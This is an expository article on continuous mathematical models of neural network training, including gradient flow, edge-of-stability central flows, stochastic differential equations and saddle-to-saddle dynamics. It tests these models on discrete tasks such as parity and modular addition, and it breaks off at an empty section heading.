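# Continuous mathematical models of discrete learned computation in neural networks

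## Discrete tasks, continuous weights and the idea of a continuum limit

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The numbers inside them vary continuously, but much of what they learn is discrete, such as whether a count is odd or what hour a clock will show five hours from now. Mathematicians who study networks mostly use continuous tools like differential equations and probability distributions. They often replace the network with an idealised one that has infinitely many neurons or layers, which is easier to analyse. The idealised network may not contain the discrete computation that the real one learned, and small tasks with known solutions are a good way to check whether it does.

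### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A network is a function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input, written as a list of numbers, and $\theta$ is the list of adjustable numbers, called weights. A toy network has a few hundred weights and a large language model has hundreds of billions. The function consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. When the task is to choose among several answers, the last layer produces one score per answer, called a logit, and the network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

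Training starts from random weights. A loss function $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ measures how wrong the network is on the training examples, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate.

It is easy to build by hand a network whose continuous weights carry out a discrete task. Take two bits, each 0 or 1, and let $s$ be their sum. The two-neuron network

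$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$$

outputs 0, 1 and 0 for $s = 0, 1, 2$, so it reports whether exactly one of the bits is 1. If you nudge any weight by one per cent, the output moves by a few hundredths at most, and rounding to the nearest whole number still gives the right answer. Adding further terms, $+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)$ and so on, makes the function zigzag between 0 and 1, and $k$ neurons are enough to tell odd from even among $k$ bits.

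### Three tasks with known answers

Sparse parity adds irrelevant bits to that odd-or-even question. The input is $n$ random bits, of which only $k$ matter, and the correct output is 1 when an odd number of those $k$ bits are 1. The network isn't told which bits matter. With $n = 40$ and $k = 3$, there are 9,880 possible triples, and knowing only two of the three relevant bits gives no better accuracy than random guessing.

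Modular addition computes $(a+b) \bmod p$. It works like arithmetic on a twelve-hour clock, where nine plus five is two. The network receives $a$ and $b$ as arbitrary symbols, without any information about their order, such as that 3 lies between 2 and 4. It produces $p$ logits, one for each possible answer. For $p = 113$ there are 12,769 input pairs, few enough to check them all.

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states. It reads symbols one at a time, moves from state to state according to a fixed table, and gives an output in each state. The automaton for parity needs only two:

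```
               --- reads 1 -->
start --> EVEN                 ODD
               <-- reads 1 ---

EVEN: outputs 0; reading a 0 leaves it in EVEN
ODD:  outputs 1; reading a 0 leaves it in ODD
```

Given the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine goes to ODD, stays there, returns to EVEN and ends in ODD. This is correct because the string has three 1s. The machine works on strings of any length with a single bit of memory, but one error makes every later answer wrong until another error cancels it. A recurrent network applies the same weights at each symbol and has to do this task with a memory made of continuous numbers.

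### Two senses of "discrete"

All three tasks are discrete, and so are the algorithms that solve them. The parity automaton, for example, has no state between EVEN and ODD. A network is also discrete in its number of neurons and layers, its number of training steps and, for a language model, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its text.

A continuum limit removes the discreteness of the machinery. *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows the move for a single layer. A finite layer averages over the $m$ neurons beneath it, and the limit replaces that average with an integral:

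$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{ij}\,g_j \quad\longrightarrow\quad \int W_{uv}\,g_v\,d\pi(v).$$

A continuous label $v$ replaces the neuron's number $j$, and $\pi$ is a probability distribution over labels. Drawing $m$ labels at random from $\pi$ recovers a finite network. Other parts of the setup also have continuum limits.

| Finite quantity | Limit | Continuous object |
|---|---|---|
| Width | infinitely many neurons | a distribution over neurons |
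| Depth | infinitely many layers, each contributing little | a differential equation running through the layers |
| Step size | steps shrink to zero | a differential equation running through training |
| Tokens | infinitely many tokens | a distribution over tokens |

None of this changes the task, since modular addition still has $p$ symbols however wide the network gets. The learned algorithm, however, may depend on which limit is taken, because one finite network can have several limits and they need not agree. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to a running total, and the corrections have to shrink as the number of layers grows or the total will grow without bound. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to shrink them. Dividing each correction by the depth gives a total that changes smoothly from layer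 to layer, while dividing by the square root of the depth gives one that follows a random diffusion. In realistic architectures the two versions reach qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which one matters more.

The infinite-width limit also depends on how it is taken, and the choice matters for one of the three tasks. In the neural tangent kernel limit, the network's internal features stay at their random starting values, while in the mean-field limit they change during training. A commenter on LawrenceC's post *the paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) reports that mean-field theory reproduces the algorithm that real networks use for modular addition and that the tangent kernel does not. If so, a correctly taken infinite-width limit can still fail to preserve the algorithm.

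A finite approximation can also lack properties of the infinite object. In *Can neural operators always be continuously discretized?*, Furuya, Puthawala and colleagues (2024) proved that some smooth, invertible maps between infinite-dimensional spaces cannot be continuously approximated by smooth, invertible maps on finite-dimensional spaces.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

Theorists study infinite networks, even though every real one is finite, because many suspect that most practical networks are "noisy, finite approximations to models of infinite size". Simon and colleagues call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis. It rests on an analogy with numerical simulation. To calculate how air flows over a wing, an engineer divides space and time into small cells. Finer cells take more computation but bring the answer closer to the solution of the true equation. On this view, increasing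 a network's width and depth is like making the grid finer.

According to the paper, the hypothesis has not yet been stated precisely or proved. The paper's working version is that finite size typically worsens a network's performance, and that savings in data, time, memory and computation compensate for this. To falsify this version, someone would have to show that finite size has a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

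This condition is hard to meet. For example, large steps push gradient descent towards regions where the loss is less sharply curved, which sometimes helps the network on new data. But Simon and colleagues also describe experiments in which a smooth flow with an explicit penalty on curvature closely follows the same path. The benefit can therefore be had without finite steps, and the hypothesis survives. It would also survive if a finite network and its limit performed equally well using different algorithms, because the condition concerns only performance. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to know what a network is computing.

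The evidence so far is mixed. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports an experiment comparing networks of width 64, 128, 256 and 512 with their infinite-width counterparts. Wider networks stayed closer to the limit in their predictions during training and in their final test error. However, the experiment used the frozen-feature limit, so the agreement is between networks that barely change internally. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a summary of the paper of the same name published by Imbue, an AI company that supports the research, gives around 10,000 as the width at which such approximations become meaningful.

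A theorem in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to a precise version of the hypothesis. It concerns networks whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution that favours a good fit to the data, rather than trained by gradient descent. A target function is learnable at infinite width from a polynomial amount of data exactly when some network of polynomial width computes it with vanishing error. Here, "polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The small zigzag network above computes parity, so parity should be learnable in this sense. The theorem does not establish whether the infinite network would also zigzag, or whether gradient descent would find the solution.

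A wide network can still depart from the infinite-width prediction if it is also deep. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) points out that small departures accumulate over layers and, in ordinary feedforward networks, become significant once depth is proportional to width. Errors also accumulate over recurrent steps, which is a problem for automata because they take one step per symbol and strings can be arbitrarily long.

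*Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) objects to treating finite width as error. In the simplest infinite-width limit, a network behaves like a physical field whose parts do not interact, and finite width introduces the interactions. Physicists would not regard forces between particles as small errors in a theory that leaves those forces out. The objection is weaker against the mean-field limit, which keeps feature learning at infinite width.

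### Learning mechanics and its critics

The hypothesis belongs to a larger programme. Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is already taking shape. Training moves a point through the space of weights much as forces move a body through physical space. Unlike most scientists, researchers who study networks have the equations of motion from the start and can record every weight at every step. The main obstacle is complexity, so the programme aims for coarse statistics over many weights, and for accurate predictions in typical cases before guarantees for every case.

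The neighbouring field of mechanistic interpretability takes trained networks apart to find the features they represent and the circuits that combine them. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and their own programme to physics. On an Imbue podcast, Simon said that it is very difficult to explain cognition from quantum physics alone, but that without atomic physics it is impossible to explain why neurons fire.

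The comparison is fair, but physics only limits which anatomies are possible and doesn't determine which one an organism has. If the analogy holds, finding EVEN and ODD inside a trained network corresponds to the biologist's work, and a theory of aggregates might never do it. The paper also predicts that learning mechanics will break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and all three tasks above roughly fit that description, so a failure on parity would not refute the programme. But tasks like these are among the few where anyone can compare a theory's account of the mechanism with a known answer, and the paper lists modular arithmetic among the nonlinear problems on which theorists have made progress.

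On the same podcast, Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, described theory's reputation among practitioners over the past five or ten years as "kind of useless or pointless". LawrenceC's post dates the loss of optimism to a 2016 paper in which Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on random labels and found that the networks memorised them. One network reached 95.2% accuracy on its randomly labelled ImageNet training images. The same networks generalise well when trained on true labels, so no measure of simplicity that ignores the data could explain why they generalise.

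In the comments below the post, LawrenceC complains that researchers in learning mechanics responded to this failure by lowering their ambitions until the field became uninteresting, and that there is still only a rudimentary theory of how training produces capable systems. The author later became slightly more positive after reading more of the mean-field work.

Simon and colleagues accept that the objects that theory can explain are primitive compared with a large language model, but they argue that theories of single pieces can be useful long before a theory of the whole exists. The best example is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, a set of rules derived from infinite-width analysis for changing learning rates and initial weights as a network gets wider. Engineers can use it to tune a small model with less compute and carry the settings over to a large one. Simon says the technique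 saw heavy use around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, so theory has contributed to frontier models. But μP is about how big the training steps should be, and applying it doesn't show engineers which algorithm the model learned.

### Three tests for an idealisation

Every continuum limit is unrealistic, so instead of judging a limit by its realism, it is more useful to ask whether it predicts a number before anyone measures it, identifies the mechanism the network learned, and comes with an error bound for the finite network.

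A model with enough free constants can nearly always produce a curve that fits the results afterwards, so the prediction test excludes such fits. Stability theory for a quadratic loss gives a good example of a prediction that passes. For gradient descent on the full training set with step size $\eta$, it gives a curvature threshold of $2/\eta$, and in typical networks the largest curvature of the loss rises to about that value and stays near it. With a step size of 0.01, one can calculate this threshold of 200 before training starts.

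A theory can predict well and still have the wrong mechanism. *Position* (McCormick, 2026) makes this argument about machine learning in the sciences, where many incompatible mechanisms can produce the same observations. For example, a four-state machine that counts 1s modulo 4 and outputs 1 whenever the count is odd agrees with the two-state parity automaton on every string, so testing inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart. To pass the mechanism test, a theory must specify which states, features or neurons carry out the computation, in enough detail that an experimenter could disprove it by inspecting or altering the network.

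The error-bound test concerns how much a particular finite network can differ from its limit. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) shows that the gap between a network with $L$ layers and its infinitely deep version shrinks like $L^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes four times the depth. At each training step, the proof uses a bound on the error in the weights to bound the error in the network's output and gradients, and then in the next weights. The result covers only linear networks, which cannot compute the parity of even two bits.

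When a bound exists for a network that can solve the task, discreteness helps because small enough errors in the logits don't change the answer. Suppose that on some input the limit's top logit exceeds every other by at least $m$, and that each logit of the finite network differs from its limiting value by less than $m/2$. The top logit can then fall by less than $m/2$ and any other can rise by less than $m/2$, so the same logit remains the largest and the two networks give the same answer. The bound has to hold at that input, because a bound that holds only on average still allows rare inputs where the finite network answers differently.

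## Gradient flow: replacing training steps with a differential equation

Gradient descent moves the weights in separate steps. To turn it into a differential equation, suppose that each step takes $\eta$ units of time, and rearrange the update rule:

$$\frac{\theta^{(t+1)}-\theta^{(t)}}{\eta} = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

The left side is a distance divided by a time. As $\eta$ goes to zero it becomes a velocity, and the rule becomes gradient flow:

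$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer, moves in a straight line at the current velocity for a short time, then recalculates the velocity. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that applying this method to gradient flow gives exactly gradient descent.

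Gradient flow is useful to theorists because they can analyze it with calculus. By the chain rule, $d\mathcal{L}/dt = -\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2$, so the loss can never rise, though it can fall very unevenly. For a few models, theorists can also solve for the whole loss curve. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) does this for models that learn to factor large tables of numbers. The version with three-index tables is closely related to modular addition, but the paper's complete solution covers only two-index tables.

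### Where the steps and the flow part company

Take a single weight $x$ with loss $\frac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature and the best value of $x$ is zero. One step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. Over the same stretch of time, the flow multiplies it by $e^{-\eta\lambda}$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at $x = 1$:

| Curvature $\lambda$ | Factor per step, descent | Factor per step, flow | Descent after 10 steps | Flow after 10 steps |
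|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.0000003 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 0.08 | 58 | about $10^{-11}$ |

At $\lambda = 1$, gradient descent and the flow nearly agree. At $\lambda = 15$, each gradient descent step jumps over the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side, which the flow never does, but both still converge to zero. At $\lambda = 25$, each step lands farther away than the last, so gradient descent diverges, while the flow converges faster than it does at the two smaller values. Gradient descent stops converging when $1-\eta\lambda$ reaches $-1$, which happens at $\lambda = 2/\eta$, or 20 here.

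With many weights, the curvature of the loss depends on the direction in weight space. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, determines the curvature in every direction, and its largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, $S(\theta)$. Along the corresponding eigenvector, the network behaves roughly like the one-weight example.

Negative curvature makes small errors from early steps grow. If the loss curves downwards with strength $m$ in some direction, two nearby paths separate like $e^{mt}$. Elkabetz and Cohen proved how small the step size must be to keep gradient descent within a chosen distance of the flow until time $t$. If every curvature stays above some positive value, one step size works for all time. If curvature can be zero but never negative, the permitted step shrinks like $1/t$, and with negative curvature it shrinks exponentially with $t$.

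That would make the theorem useless for most networks, whose losses have negative curvature. But the same paper shows that networks with linear or ReLU-type activations, started near zero, follow paths where the negative curvature is fairly mild. It uses this to prove that gradient descent on deep linear networks reaches a global minimum from almost every random start near zero. In its experiments on simple networks, reducing the step size often barely changed the path. So gradient flow has an error bound, though a very pessimistic one. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, note that as long as training is stable, the flow fits real training much better than such bounds imply, and that nobody has explained why.

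### The edge of stability

On a fixed quadratic, gradient descent is stable if the curvature is below $2/\eta$. In a network, the curvature changes during training and tends to rise. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) showed that the sharpness climbs to $2/\eta$ and the weights begin to oscillate, as they would on a quadratic, but training doesn't diverge. The sharpness hovers near the threshold while the loss fluctuates over short periods but falls over long ones. When the learning rate was cut partway through training, the sharpness immediately started climbing again and stopped at the new, higher threshold. Simon and colleagues count this among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, which they compare to Hooke's and Ohm's laws.

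In one run by Cohen and colleagues, a Vision Transformer (a transformer that classifies images) trained with $\eta = 0.01$ reached the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900. A second direction of weight space reached it at around step 3,600. Gradient flow approximated the run well until the run first reached the threshold, and then the two took different paths.

A loss with two weights is enough to show why training survives. This is a slightly simplified form of an example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*:

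$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,y\,x^2 - \varepsilon\,(x+y).$$

Here $y$ is the curvature in the $x$ direction, and the small number $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the loss pushes it up. Each step adds $\eta(\varepsilon - x^2/2)$ to $y$, so $y$ climbs while $x$ is small. Once $y$ passes $2/\eta$, each step overshoots $x = 0$ and $x$ swings back and forth with growing size. This overshooting brings the curvature back down, because $y$ falls when $x^2$ exceeds $2\varepsilon$. The swings shrink after $y$ drops below $2/\eta$, and $y$ can eventually climb again.

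### Central flows

Cohen and colleagues turned this feedback into a corrected differential equation, the central flow, which describes the smoothed path and leaves out the zigzags. Suppose that only one direction $u$ is oscillating, and write the weights as an average plus a displacement, $\theta = \bar\theta + xu$. Expanding the gradient around the average gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \nabla\mathcal{L}(\bar\theta) + x\,S(\bar\theta)\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta).$$

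Now average over the oscillations. The middle term disappears because the positive and negative values of $x$ cancel, but $x^2$ is never negative, so the last term survives. With $\sigma^2$ for the average of $x^2$, the smoothed path obeys

$$\frac{d\bar\theta}{dt} = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\bar\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta).$$

This is gradient flow plus a force that reduces sharpness. The remaining unknown is $\sigma^2$. Since the sharpness stays near $2/\eta$ in practice, the authors required it to stay there exactly, and only one value does that:

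$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S,\,-\nabla\mathcal{L}\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

In the two-weight example, the formula gives $\sigma^2 = 2\varepsilon$, the size at which the upward push on $y$ balances the downward push. When several directions oscillate at once, a covariance matrix replaces $\sigma^2$, and no curvature must rise above $2/\eta$. The result is equivalent to gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, moving along the boundary when it gets there.

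To test this, they ran gradient descent and its central flow from the same starting weights on six architectures. Three image networks (a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer) classified a subset of CIFAR-10, and three sequence models (an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba model) learned to sort, which is a discrete task. Gradient descent generally stayed close to its central flow in weight space but moved much farther from ordinary gradient flow. During part of the Vision Transformer run, the weights oscillated along three directions. These oscillations looked erratic, but the predicted variance along each direction matched the smoothed measurement. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss, by adding $\sigma^2/\eta$ for each oscillating direction to the loss on the central path. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability*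 (2025) also reports approximate agreement on a fully connected network, VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

This is a strong result on the prediction test, since the formula for $\sigma^2$ has no constants to fit. The result on the mechanism test is less clear. Unlike an infinite-width limit, the central flow keeps every weight, so if it ends close enough to the trained transformer, it should contain whatever sorting circuit the transformer learned. But finding that circuit still requires analyzing the network. Cohen and colleagues treat the loss as a black box, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how the sharpness penalty affects learning.

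The approximation gets worse as the learning rate increases, and it is usually less accurate with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, than with squared error. It also gets worse as the activation function changes from a smooth curve to a ReLU. This matters for discrete tasks, where ReLU networks are a natural choice, as in the zigzag network that computes parity.

The derivation of the central flow is heuristic and has no error bound. Letting $\eta$ go to zero can't make it rigorous, because the threshold $2/\eta$ then goes to infinity and the sharpness never reaches it. Berthier instead keeps the learning rate fixed and models the loss as a steep valley with a gentle slope of relative size $\varepsilon$ along its floor, then lets $\varepsilon$ go to zero. Three timescales separate in this limit. The oscillating weights flip sign every step, the size of the oscillation changes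 over about $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$ steps, and the drift along the valley takes about $\varepsilon^{-1}$ steps. The central flow is the equation for the drift. The calculation matches terms order by order without proving convergence, so Berthier presents the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

### Finer flows and adaptive optimisers

The central flow holds the sharpness exactly at $2/\eta$, whereas in real runs the sharpness first overshoots and wobbles. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces this by giving the size of the weights' oscillation its own differential equation. The size lags behind the sharpness, which produces the overshoot. *Rod Flow* (2026) treats each pair of consecutive weight settings as the two ends of a rod and tracks the rod's midpoint and extent. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) shows that rod flow and central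 flow both follow from one function of two consecutive weight settings. Rod flow averages over the step-by-step oscillation but keeps the slower changes in its size, while central flow averages over both.

Large models usually train with Adam or AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient has been, and adds momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. Cohen and colleagues analyzed the division but not the momentum. In a simplified version with one step size shared by all weights, they found that the oscillations set the effective step size to $2/S$ on average, the largest stable value at the current weights, so an equation that ignores the oscillations does not capture this effect.

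*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains that earlier continuous models of Adam did little to describe its oscillations because they either shrank the step size to zero, which removes the oscillations, or did not cover the oscillating regime. Regis and Chewi have since derived central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW. In their AdamW run on a small fully connected network, both the central flow and the rod flow followed the real weights more closely than the oscillation-free equation.

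### Minibatch noise as a stochastic differential equation

All of these flows assume that every step uses the full training set. In practice each step uses a minibatch, a random sample of $b$ examples, so the gradient is the true one plus noise with covariance $\Sigma/b$. One step adds noise of variance $\eta^2\Sigma/b$ to the weights in $\eta$ units of time, which is a rate of $\eta\Sigma/b$. A random process with the same average motion and the same rate is

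$$d\theta = -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta/b}\;\Sigma^{1/2}\,dW,$$

where $W$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) motivates the equation by this kind of matching. According to *A continuous-time analysis of distributed stochastic gradient* (2018), its error is of order $\eta$, and an extra term reduces that to order $\eta^2$. These are "weak" errors, so they apply to averages over many runs, and any particular run can be much farther off.

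The learning rate and batch size appear in the equation only as the ratio $\eta/b$, so doubling both should halve the number of steps and leave training otherwise unchanged. Engineers use this rule, but Adam needs a different one. When noise dominates the gradient, the gradient's size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{b}$. Adam divides by that size, so its effective step is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{b}$. To keep the ratio $\eta\sqrt{b}/b$ constant, $\eta$ should grow like $\sqrt{b}$. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derived stochastic equations for Adam and the related optimizer RMSProp, and confirmed the square-root rule in vision and language experiments.

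Later work has largely supported the rule. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extended it to weight decay, the gradual shrinking of weights in AdamW, and found that learning rates transferred between batch sizes only when the rule was used. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) used related rules for AdamW and reports constant loss up to a critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns. However, a single rule may not suit every direction in weight space. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) analysed a noisy quadratic and found that directions with different ratios of curvature to noise can favour different rules.

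The one-weight quadratic also shows when the stochastic equation fails. Add noise of variance $\nu$ to each gradient, and let $q_k$ be the average of $x^2$ after $k$ steps. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) gives the exact recursion:

$$q_{k+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,q_k + \eta^2\nu.$$

The true value settles at $\frac{\eta\nu}{2\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\eta\lambda/2}$, while the stochastic equation settles at $\frac{\eta\nu}{2\lambda}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the equation's value is 5 per cent too low at $\lambda = 1$ and only a quarter of the true value at $\lambda = 15$. At $\lambda = 25$, the true value grows without limit, but the equation still gives a finite one. In the paper's simulations, the two agree almost exactly.

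Large batches don't make the stochastic differential equation a better model at the edge of stability, because as the noise goes to zero the equation becomes gradient flow, which Cohen and colleagues point out is a poor model there. The shape of the noise also matters. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) stresses that with a finite training set the noise is degenerate, meaning that it has no component in some directions, and a good model has to reproduce this.

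Minibatch training also has its own stability boundary. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) found that instability sets in when the curvature of the minibatch loss, measured along the minibatch gradient and averaged over batches, reaches $2/\eta$. The sharpness of the full loss can be below $2/\eta$ at that point. Whether a smooth central path exists for minibatch training is an open question.

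### What averaging removes

The central flow describes the oscillations only by their variance. The network's output on a single example changes smoothly under the central flow, but in a real run it can swing from step to step. If two logits are nearly tied on some input, the network's answer may therefore depend on which step's weights the developer saves.

At very large learning rates, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, but the central flow never does. Berthier demonstrates this by removing the $-\varepsilon x$ term from the two-weight example. Without that small push, $x$ decays almost to zero before $y$ reaches the threshold. There is then too little oscillation to keep $y$ from rising past $2/\eta$. By the time $x$ has grown large enough to matter, the correction is so large that the run diverges. In the central flow for the same loss, $y$ stops at $2/\eta$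 because the flow doesn't account for how small $x$ has become.

The stochastic equation doesn't represent individual batches. Suppose that one training example in 10,000 has an unusually large gradient, and that each batch holds 100 examples. The example affects about one step in a hundred, and on that step it makes the weights jump. The equation replaces these jumps with continuous noise of the same variance. A single jump can matter a great deal near the stability boundary, where *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that a destabilising perturbation sets off a spike in the loss.

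## Sudden learning from smooth equations, and smooth curves from sudden steps

Gradient flow changes the weights smoothly, yet the loss often has long plateaus between short, steep drops. Conversely, a language model's loss can fall along a smooth curve while the model learns skills one at a time. So it is hard to tell from an equation or a loss curve whether a network learned something in steps.

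### A linear network with sudden transitions

The simplest staircase-shaped learning curve comes from a network with one hidden layer and no ReLU, whose output is $W_2W_1x$. The network can only represent linear functions, but training it is a nonlinear problem because the two weight matrices multiply each other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved its gradient flow in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*.

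Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Everything the network can learn is then in the table of correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, each of which pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs and has a strength $s$. If the initial weights line up with the modes, the modes don't affect one another, and two numbers describe each one: a weight $w_1$ into the hidden layer and a weight $w_2$ out of it. The mode contributes $\frac{1}{2}(s-w_1w_2)^2$ to the loss, so gradient flow gives

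$$\tau\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s-w_1w_2),\qquad \tau\frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s-w_1w_2),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. Under these equations $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ grow at the same rate, so weights that start equal stay equal. Let $a = w_1w_2$ be the amount of the mode that the network has learned. By the product rule, $\tau\,da/dt = (w_1^2+w_2^2)(s-a)$, and with equal weights this becomes

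$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

This is the logistic equation, which also describes an epidemic. Growth is slow at first because there is little to grow from, then fast, then slow again as $a$ approaches $s$. Integrating from a starting value $a_0$ and setting $a = s/2$ gives the half-way time:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}.$$

With $a_0 = 0.001$, a mode of strength 2 reaches half its final value at about $1.9\tau$ and a mode of strength 1 at about $3.5\tau$. When the stronger mode is halfway, the weaker one is at about 4 per cent of its final value.

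Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulated networks that started from small random weights, which don't line up with the modes. The networks trained on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features that followed a tree-like hierarchy. The formula approximated linear networks well and a network with tanh neurons reasonably well (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function), although the researchers expected the tanh result to depend on the task.

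It does for the tasks in this report. In sparse parity with two or more relevant bits, the correct answer has no correlation with any single input bit. In modular addition, knowing $a$ alone leaves every answer equally likely. In both cases the correlation table contains nothing useful, so a linear network has no mode to learn.

### Saddles and vanishing initial weights

When $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both zero, the gradient is zero, but increasing both weights together lowers the loss. The origin is therefore a saddle. With several modes there are many saddles. At each one, the network has fully learned some modes and has zero weight on the others. A network that starts near the origin stays there for a while, learns the strongest mode, stays near the next saddle for a while, and so on.

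Smaller initial weights make the staircase sharper. According to the formula, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent of a mode's final value takes $(\tau/2s)\ln 81$, or about $2.2\tau/s$, regardless of $a_0$, but the wait before the rise grows as $a_0$ shrinks. For a mode of strength 1, the half-way time is $3.5\tau$ at $a_0 = 10^{-3}$, $6.9\tau$ at $10^{-6}$ and $13.8\tau$ at $10^{-12}$. Measured in units of $\ln(1/a_0)$, the rise becomes instantaneous as $a_0$ approaches zero. This limit turns a smooth process into a sequence of jumps, unlike most continuum limits, which make a discrete process smooth.

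*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) proved this for linear regression in which each coefficient $\beta_i$ is the product of two weights, and gave an algorithm that computes every jump. For each coefficient, the algorithm keeps a running total of the downhill slope of the loss, $-\partial L/\partial\beta_i$, over rescaled time. A coefficient stays at zero while its total is strictly between $-1$ and $1$. When a total reaches either limit, the solution jumps to the point with the lowest loss at which coefficients with total $1$ are not negative, coefficients with total $-1$ are not positive, and all the others are zero. The totals then change at new rates until another one reaches a limit.

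With uncorrelated inputs and true coefficients $(2, 1)$, the slopes at the origin are 2 and 1, so the first total reaches 1 at time 0.5 and the solution jumps to $(2, 0)$. The second total reaches 1 at time 1, and the solution jumps to $(2, 1)$. In real time these jumps happen at roughly $0.5\ln(1/\alpha)$ and $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the initial weights. These times agree with the half-way formula, since weights of size $\alpha$ have a product of size $\alpha^2$.

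With correlated inputs, staged learning can remove pieces as well as add them. In one of the paper's examples, the solution moves from $(0,0)$ to $(0.2, 0)$, then to $(0, 1.6)$, and finally to the correct answer, $(-0.2, 2)$. The network learns the first coefficient with the wrong sign, returns it to zero, and later learns it with the correct sign.

The theorem passes the prediction test for small enough weights, but Pesme and Flammarion give no error bound or rate at which the real path approaches the jumps. In their experiments, the agreement between the path and the jumps quickly worsened after each saddle.

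Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied deeper networks with ReLU-like neurons, near saddles where some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They proved that if training starts close enough to such a saddle, gradient flow stays nearby for a long time, while those neurons' weights stay small but settle into a direction. They used this result to design a training algorithm called neuron pursuit. It first trains a network with one neuron in each layer, then repeatedly adds a neuron in a computed place with computed weights and trains again.

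Neuron pursuit is less well established than the regression algorithm as a description of the real dynamics. Kumar and Haupt observed in experiments that gradient descent moves from one such saddle to the next, but they could not prove it, and they describe saddle-to-saddle learning throughout training as an open problem for deeper networks. Neuron pursuit can therefore train a good network without following the steps gradient descent would have taken.

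### Staged learning in other architectures

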